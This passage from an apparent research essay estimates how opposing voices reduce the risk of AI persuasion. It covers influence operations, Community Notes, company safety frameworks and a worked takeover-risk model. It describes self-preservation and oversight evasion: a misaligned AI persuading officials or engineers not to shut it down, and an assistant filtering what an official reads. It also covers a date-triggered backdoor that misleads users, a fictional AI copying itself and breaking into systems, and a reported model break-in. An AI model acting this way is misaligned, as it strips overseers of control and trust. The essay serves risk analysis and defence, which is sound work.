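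*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* makes a similar criticism and proposes counting individual conversations between people and AI. It quotes Anthropic, which found a network of fake personas for hire and then said in 2025 that investigators needed new ways to assess operations built on relationships.

Each company also sees only part of a campaign. ChatGPT refused to help someone linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). A refusal is faster than exposing a campaign, but the person can try another model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that operators may use different models for different parts of the work. If they run a downloaded model on their own computers, no AI company sees their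 requests.

Social media companies and outside researchers each see evidence that the other can miss. DiResta's *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* explains that platforms can see technical clues such as login patterns, while outsiders can follow a campaign from one platform to another. Neither necessarily learns whether the campaign achieved anything. For example, Washington Free Beacon's *Chinese Fake Accounts Push Anti-Data Center Drive* reports that X announced it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese fake accounts. That figure measures the size of the network but not its influence.

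OpenAI had its own interests at stake in the Chinese campaigns. It depends on data centres, and fake accounts had falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had leaked. By the logic of Milgrom and Roberts, this self-interest was useful because it gave OpenAI a reason to publish. About six weeks after OpenAI released its report, Rep. Gooden's office (2026) cited it in a July letter to the US Justice Department about foreign influence on AI debates.

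These reports are about customers who misuse a product, but the incentive could reverse if the manipulator were OpenAI's own model. A company that found its best model manipulating its staff would have commercial reasons to keep quiet, and the staff deciding whether to publish might be the ones it had persuaded.

### Fact-checks and crowd-written notes

The work of correcting individual claims has shifted from professionals towards volunteers. Meta ended its partnership with outside fact-checkers in the United States in 2025 and began replacing them with notes written by users, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Meta based the change on X's Community Notes, where volunteers write corrections and rate one another's. X shows a note to everyone only if people who normally disagree rate it helpful, which makes the system difficult for one political faction to control.

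The notes are usually accurate, and they affect what people post and share. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found 97% of the COVID-19 notes it examined entirely accurate, and a separate study in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared. *Can Crowdchecking Curb Misinformation?* (INFORMS, 2026) reports that a public note can also prompt people to retract their own misleading posts. The volunteers still rely partly on professionals, since their notes on familiar falsehoods tend to build on published fact-checks.

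Most notes come late. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) found that the median wait for a post's first helpful note was 15.3 hours, and the average was 65.7 hours. According to *Needs More Ratings* (2026), notes have historically appeared after about 80% of a post's engagement (likes, replies, reposts and so on) has already occurred.

We can roughly estimate a note's effect on total reposts from its timing and its effect on later reposts. Suppose 80 of a post's 100 reposts come before the note and 20 after it. If the note cut later reposts by 46%, there would have been about 37 of them without it. The note therefore prevented about 17 of 117 reposts, or 15%. For 91% of posts with at least one proposed note, X never shows a note.

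The delay comes from collecting enough ratings from people who disagree with one another, not from a shortage of people who can spot the error. *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (2025) reports that on over 99% of misleading posts with a note, some user had already replied with a fact-check before the note appeared. On divisive topics, raters often never agree. In *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026), 30.2% of displayed notes later disappeared, and notes on political posts were more likely to do so. Emergencies are harder still. During two hurricanes in 2024, only 10% of the prominent false claims sampled by ISD, a think tank that studies disinformation, received a visible note, and those notes took an average of 46 hours to appear.

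AI can write more Community Notes, but people still have to rate them. X has accepted notes from AI writers since September 2025, and the number of helpful notes per day has risen by 86%. But R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* found that most notes, whether from AI or people, never get enough ratings. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), the AI-written notes that succeeded took a median of 7.4 hours to be approved, compared with 5.9 for human ones. An attacker could slow approval further, because even a small share of bad raters can keep helpful notes from appearing, according to research described in *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025).

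The crowd is also becoming less independent of AI suppliers. In June 2026, a single AI writer drafted 52% of the notes on display, according to Miller and colleagues. It uses versions of Grok and comes from SpaceXAI, the company that runs X. 42% of posts with a helpful note had only AI-written ones. Human raters still decide what appears, and the writer's code is public. But if Grok spread a falsehood itself, or shared the error of another model that spread one, the AI writer might not detect it.

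### Why private conversations are harder to watch

All these defences rely on public material. Volunteers attach notes to posts that anyone can read, and watchdogs find fake accounts by comparing what they publish. If an AI assistant privately accuses a politician's adviser, the politician has nothing to compare the accusation with and is the only person who could notice that it is false. If the same claim appeared in a public post, thousands of readers could check it, including some who know the subject.

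One AI safety writer has described how someone inside an AI company could exploit this before an election. Most safety tests happen before release, so a person with the right access could add hidden instructions afterwards. Outsiders sometimes extract and publish such instructions, which gives some protection. But the company could also train the model to change its behaviour only when it sees a particular date, and to mislead users only in certain places. Users would struggle to notice, because they mostly ask about things they don't know. Those who did notice an error would probably think it was a malfunction.

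A misaligned AI could try something similar without an accomplice. Whoever holds the records would be best placed to discover it, such as the developer or, for a conversation at work, the employer. They would need a reason to look, and they might have to search millions of harmless conversations. A warden inside the conversation makes that search unnecessary, but someone has to install it beforehand. In experiments, it cut manipulation by more than half.

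### Defenders who have to obey the law

Some AI safety researchers argue that even if well-behaved AIs as capable as the attacker existed and wanted to stop it, they would be at a disadvantage because their owners have to obey the law. An attacker could break into computers, spend stolen money and copy itself wherever it liked. To stop an AI running on someone's computer, a defender would need that person's permission or powers like those of the police. If the attacker could gain control without breaking any law, even a defender with police powers would have no grounds to intervene.

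Persuasion fits this argument well because talking an official into a bad decision is usually legal. An attacker willing to break the law could also read the official's stolen messages, forge documents or use blackmail. A defender may not even be allowed to see what the official has been told.

The researchers add that overlapping defences can still fail if the attacker wins in one area that is enough for a takeover. Strong computer security would not help much if the AI could persuade the person with the password. They rate the current balance between attack and defence in persuading individuals as unclear, and call their ratings speculative.

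One reply is that legitimacy gives defenders resources that an outlaw lacks. They can raise money and hire people openly, speak with public credibility and work with the authorities. Companies may share records with an investigator they trust, and courts can order them to. Officials can act on a warning by switching a system off, which counter-argument alone cannot do.

The researchers illustrate this with a fictional logistics AI that passes its safety tests, hides copies of itself in secondary systems and exploits weaknesses in partner firms' warehouse control systems. Security software and wider monitoring detect the unusual activity, and people use AI advice to plan a response and shut the system down. The defenders succeed because the AI has interfered with computers that other people own and watch. An AI that only talked to people would leave fewer such traces.

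Legal limits on defenders are probably weakest inside the company that develops the AI. The company can usually record its models' conversations with its engineers and let an outside auditor read the transcripts without a warrant. But arranging access takes time, and an engineer may need only an afternoon to make a decision that the model could influence, so the company would have to give the auditor permission before anyone suspected the model.

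## How the assumption changes a risk estimate

A company is more likely to let an auditor read its model's conversations in advance if it already thinks manipulation is a serious risk. That judgment depends heavily on how much opposition the company expects a manipulative AI to meet, which published assessments rarely quantify.

### What AI companies count

Several AI developers publish frameworks that list dangerous capabilities and say how the company will respond when a model reaches them. The April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* includes a level for harmful manipulation, which Google calls exploratory. A model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, enough to cause additional harm on a severe scale.

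Google DeepMind (2026) describes randomly assigning people to an AI that steers them or to a comparison without AI, then measuring how the two groups' attitudes and behaviour differ. Nobody in this design argues the other side, so it measures the effect of one-sided persuasion.

Google does consider opponents when it decides how carefully to guard the model against theft. It recommends a lower level of security than it does for models that greatly speed up AI research, partly because harm from manipulation would build up slowly and partly because of "the viability of social defenses against large-scale misuse". Google therefore assumes that society would resist, but doesn't estimate how much difference this would make. The assumption is reasonable for a mass campaign, which journalists and rivals can see.

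The assumption has little bearing on a model that manipulates Google's own engineers. The manipulation level doesn't cover that case because it applies only to people misusing a model. A misaligned model would come under another part of the framework, which covers models that can get around basic oversight. Google may take its own defences into account there, but it doesn't discuss persuasion.

OpenAI has changed its position more than once. Its December 2023 framework listed persuasion as one of four risks. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the highest threshold for persuasion, which was roughly a model that could get almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. That threshold depended only on the model's persuasive strength and made no allowance for opponents.

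In the second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company stopped tracking persuasion. It explained that many of the challenges need solutions "at a systemic or societal level" and that persuasion did not meet its criteria. To qualify, a risk must:

- have a plausible route to severe harm;
- be measurable;
- be able to kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage;
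- be new, in the sense that nobody could cause the same harm without advanced AI;
- be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

OpenAI didn't say which of these criteria persuasion fails. Counter-persuasion matters most for the last one, because a false belief does less lasting harm if someone can correct it later. Later correction may limit the harm from a voter's mistaken view of tax policy, but not from an engineer's decision to leave a misaligned AI running if the AI then takes control. Mowshowitz agreed that persuasion needs a response from society but thought OpenAI should also have kept tracking it.

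OpenAI still covers some of the risk in other categories. It studies whether models can undermine their safeguards, for example by deceiving people or colluding with the models that oversee them. By studying collusion, OpenAI allows for the possibility that the defenders won't oppose the attacker at all.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European law, also covers manipulation. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of the framework's other three risks, but is still in the early stages of working out how to assess manipulation. It expects monitoring after release to be more useful than testing beforehand. That makes sense for influence operations that use ChatGPT, but monitoring would start too late if a model had already manipulated the staff deciding whether to release it.

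These rules may soon change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was replacing the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI was still applying the existing framework on 1 September, when it published *Path to Astra*, an assessment of its next model.

### What wider assessments count

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* relies on one-sided effects too. Its table of representative experiments includes some that compare AI with human persuaders, but none of the listed effects was measured after an opponent replied. In the experiment closest to an official's working day, 108 people worked with 40,000-word documents and had money at stake. An AI trying to sabotage their work raised their error rate by 40 percentage points in half an hour.

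The report says manipulation might be harder outside the laboratory partly because people may encounter several competing viewpoints, which "could limit the impact of any one source". It doesn't estimate by how much, so readers who want a net effect must estimate the reduction themselves.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the risk of an AI takeover in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report first circulated in 2021. Carlsmith multiplied six probabilities to reach about a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070, and later raised the estimate to more than 10%. The fifth probability was a 40% chance that misaligned AI systems already seeking power in harmful ways would go on to disempower humanity permanently.

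In Carlsmith's scenarios, persuasion is one of several ways AI systems might gain power, and people could resist with help from other AI systems. The 40% therefore already accounts for opposition, although Carlsmith gives it no separate probability. Someone who thinks AI defenders will be stronger than Carlsmith expected could lower that figure, but the mere possibility of defenders is not a reason to lower it.

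*AI 2027* also includes opponents, but its writers decide whether those opponents succeed, so it doesn't estimate how much they reduce the risk. In one ending, the oversight committee votes to keep using Agent-4, which leads to a takeover. In a second ending, the committee votes the other way, and the company investigates the AI and replaces it.

### Where rivals enter the cost of a vote

Chen and colleagues developed their 2025 framework to find out whether chatbots are a cheaper way to win votes than advertisements. They multiply the number of people reached by the effect on each person to estimate votes gained. To get the price of a vote, they divide:

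**Cost per persuaded voter = cost of reaching one person ÷ effect on each person reached**

The chatbot estimate uses the 5-point effect that remained after five weeks in the study's own experiment. Recruiting someone for a conversation through a paid survey site cost about $2.39, which works out to about $48 per person persuaded (2.39 ÷ 0.05). Using Meta ads to recruit people for unpaid conversations raised the cost to $74.

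An advertisement costs about 5 cents per viewing, but people outside an experiment can look away. So Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of the experimental effect would remain in real life. The median answer was 14% and the lowest was 1%. Chen and colleagues used the lowest, which reduces the effect from 5 percentage points to 0.05 and gives a cost of $100 per vote.

The comparison depends heavily on that choice. With the median answer, a vote won by advertising costs about $7, far less than one won by a chatbot. Chen and colleagues did not reduce the chatbot's effect, and they warn that this may overstate it, because survey participants engaged more with the chatbot than people who arrived through Meta did. If only 14% of the chatbot's effect survived as well, each vote won by the chatbot would cost about $340 to $530.

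A rival could change this calculation in several ways. If the other side also reaches the same voter and undoes half the effect, the cost of each vote doubles:

**Cost per persuaded voter = cost of reaching one person ÷ (effect × share that survives the reply)**

Rivals can also raise the cost of reaching people. Chen and colleagues note that advertising prices tend to rise near an election because several campaigns are bidding. According to Google's figures, 1,000 viewings cost between $2.70 and $8.10, but campaign professionals suggested $50, based on the 2024 election. Competition may explain part of that gap.

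Finally, rivals also win votes. Chen and colleagues estimate that showing their Meta advertisement to 130 million Americans would produce about 57,000 votes. If the other party did the same and won 57,000 votes back, the election result would not change. Each party would still pay the same amount per vote, though, because either would lose 57,000 votes by stopping. A campaign deciding whether to buy a chatbot should therefore look at the cost per vote, while someone worried about the election result should subtract the rival's votes.

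Two parties' campaigns might not cancel out exactly, even with the same model and the same budget. In their 2026 benchmark, Chen and colleagues found that models were substantially more persuasive when arguing for a policy, which was the Democratic position, than against it.

### A worked estimate

We can't infer the chance of an AI takeover from the cost of winning a vote, or treat a 13-point change in opinion as a 13% chance of success. A much smaller change could decide a close referendum, while an engineer who has become 13 points more sympathetic to an AI might still switch it off.

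An estimate for takeover needs at least four inputs. They are the chance that a misaligned AI attempts to influence a decision, the chance that its targets hear no capable opponent, and its chances of success without and with opposition:

**Risk = chance of an attempt × [(chance of no opponent × success without one) + (chance of an opponent × success despite one)]**

In the first of two hypothetical cases, an AI runs a mass campaign to defeat a referendum on shutting it down. In the second, it tries to persuade the few officials who could order the shutdown themselves. "Success" means that the AI stays on because of its persuasion, which falls short of a takeover. The inputs below are all assumptions, chosen to illustrate the calculation.

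| Assumed input | Mass campaign | Small circle |
|---|---|---|
| The AI attempts it | 20% | 20% |
| Targets hear no capable opponent | 5% | 60% |
| It succeeds without opposition | 30% | 30% |
| It succeeds despite opposition | 2% | 10% |
| **Resulting risk** | **0.7%** | **4.4%** |

The first and third inputs are the same in both columns so that only opposition differs. A public campaign would almost certainly attract opponents, whereas officials might hear only from the AI that briefs them. The 10% figure is based on a defender cutting the AI's success by two-thirds. The warden achieved about that reduction in simulated conversations and a somewhat smaller one with people.

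An estimate that ignores opposition would put both risks at 6%. Accounting for opposition makes the mass campaign about a ninth as likely to succeed, but reduces the risk from the small circle by only about a quarter. Optimists and pessimists could therefore each be right about the case they usually have in mind.

Most of the difference comes from the chance of hearing no opponent. In the mass campaign, raising only that chance, from 5% to 60%, increases the risk from 0.7% to 3.8%. Raising only the success rate against opponents, from 2% to 10%, increases the risk from 0.7% to 2.2%.

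The next table changes one input at a time over a range that someone might reasonably defend. These ranges are assumptions too.

| Input | Mass campaign | Small circle |
|---|---|---|
| The AI attempts it | 5–50% gives 0.2–1.7% | 5–50% gives 1.1–11% |
| Targets hear no capable opponent | 1–20% gives 0.5–1.5% | 10–95% gives 2.4–5.8% |
| It succeeds without opposition | 15–60% gives 0.5–1.0% | 15–60% gives 2.6–8.0% |
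| It succeeds despite opposition | 0.5–6% gives 0.4–1.4% | 2–25% gives 3.8–5.6% |

Within each case, the chance of an attempt affects the estimate most, because it multiplies every other input and people disagree widely about it. Persuasion experiments can't narrow that disagreement, since the chance depends on how likely AI systems are to be misaligned and what goals they would have. The next most important inputs are the two about opposition for the mass campaign, and how well the AI does unopposed for the small circle.

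The calculation also helps to compare defences. Suppose a better defender reduced the AI's success rate against opposition in the small circle from 10% to 3%. The risk would fall only from 4.4% to 3.8%, because most of the time the officials would never hear the defender. If they instead heard the existing defender nine times out of ten, the risk would fall to 2.4%. Doing both would cut it to 1.1%.

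The estimate should use the chance that officials hear no capable opponent at the moment the AI makes its attempt, rather than on an average day. Suppose officials meet without a capable opponent on only one day in ten. An AI that knows their calendar can wait for that day, so the right input would be close to 100% rather than 10%, and the estimated risk would be close to the 6% obtained by ignoring opposition altogether.

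Neither the 1-in-1,000 estimate nor Barnes's figures give separate probabilities for these inputs, so it is hard to tell how much opposition the estimates already account for, or how to adjust them for new evidence about AI defenders.

### Counting the same opposition twice

Lowering an estimate to allow for opposition is a mistake if the estimate already reflects that opposition. For example, Kalla and Broockman's average effect for late contact in general elections comes from contested races. Halving it because the other side will respond would count the usual response twice.

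The advertising figures from Chen and colleagues carry the same risk. The experts estimated how advertisements perform in real life, where rivals also advertise, and the price came from a contested election. Halving the median expert's estimate of the effect to allow for rivals would probably be unjustified, and it would double the cost of a vote from $7 to $14.

Even experiments with a single persuader include some opposition. Participants have already heard arguments about immigration or taxes from politicians, friends and the news. If researchers question them again five weeks later, the remaining effect also reflects whatever they heard in between. The 5-point effect that Chen and colleagues used for chatbots was measured after such a gap. But the experiment did not include an opponent who knew what the chatbot had told people and tried to rebut it.

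How far to lower a measured effect depends on how much more opposition there would be than in the setting where researchers measured it. On a familiar political issue where both parties already campaign, the difference may be very small. A public campaign by a misaligned AI could provoke much more opposition, because governments and AI companies would have reasons to respond to it that they don't have with an ordinary advertisement. An official who hears a secret accusation might encounter less opposition than the participants in a typical experiment, who at least knew that the subject was controversial. The measured effect might then need to be raised instead of lowered.

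Double counting could also affect safety frameworks. Google defines its manipulation level partly by expected harm, so an assessor could reasonably judge that a model falls short of it because society would resist. Google also uses society's resistance as a reason not to recommend stronger security for models that do reach the level. The same journalists and rival campaigns could therefore be counted twice, first to lower the estimated danger and then to justify weaker protection against it. Nothing in the framework shows that Google has made this mistake, but it contains no rule for avoiding it.

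### Defenders who fail together

The opposite mistake is to assume that defenders fail independently. Suppose an official has four possible sources of a second opinion: another AI, the safety team, an experienced colleague and a newspaper. Each has a 50% chance of failing to reach the official before the decision. If the failures are independent, the chance that all four fail is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6%.

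Now suppose there is a 40% chance that the AI assistant controls everything the official reads and keeps all four sources out. The rest of the time, each source fails independently one time in six. Each still fails 50% of the time overall, so anyone who checked them one by one would see no difference. But the chance that all four fail is now just over 40%.

In the small-circle estimate, using 6% for the chance of no opponent gives a risk of about 2.3%. Using 40% gives 3.6%.

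A single mistake by the people in charge can also make several defences fail together. During testing in 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Constantin, OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated its abilities. This was a computer break-in, not a case of persuasion, but the same error could also weaken defences against persuasion. A company that underestimates a model might give it access to more staff, skip an outside audit and see no reason to warn anyone.

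OpenAI has since made monitoring compulsory when training its most capable models, which requires roughly 20% more computing power. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. That could be fast enough to interrupt an afternoon's conversation with an engineer, if the system recognised the conversation as worrying. Break-ins are probably easier to detect than misleading advice, so a low failure rate at detecting break-ins shouldn't be used to estimate how often misleading advice would be missed.

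Defenders can also succeed for a shared reason. If one engineer notices that the AI has lied and tells the others, the safety team may check its logs, the auditor may ask harder questions and officials may trust it less. An estimate that treated these responses as independent would miss how quickly one discovery could strengthen them all. An assessor can account for shared successes and failures by first estimating the chance of the shared cause, such as an assistant that filters everything or a company that underestimates its model, and then estimating the risk with and without it.
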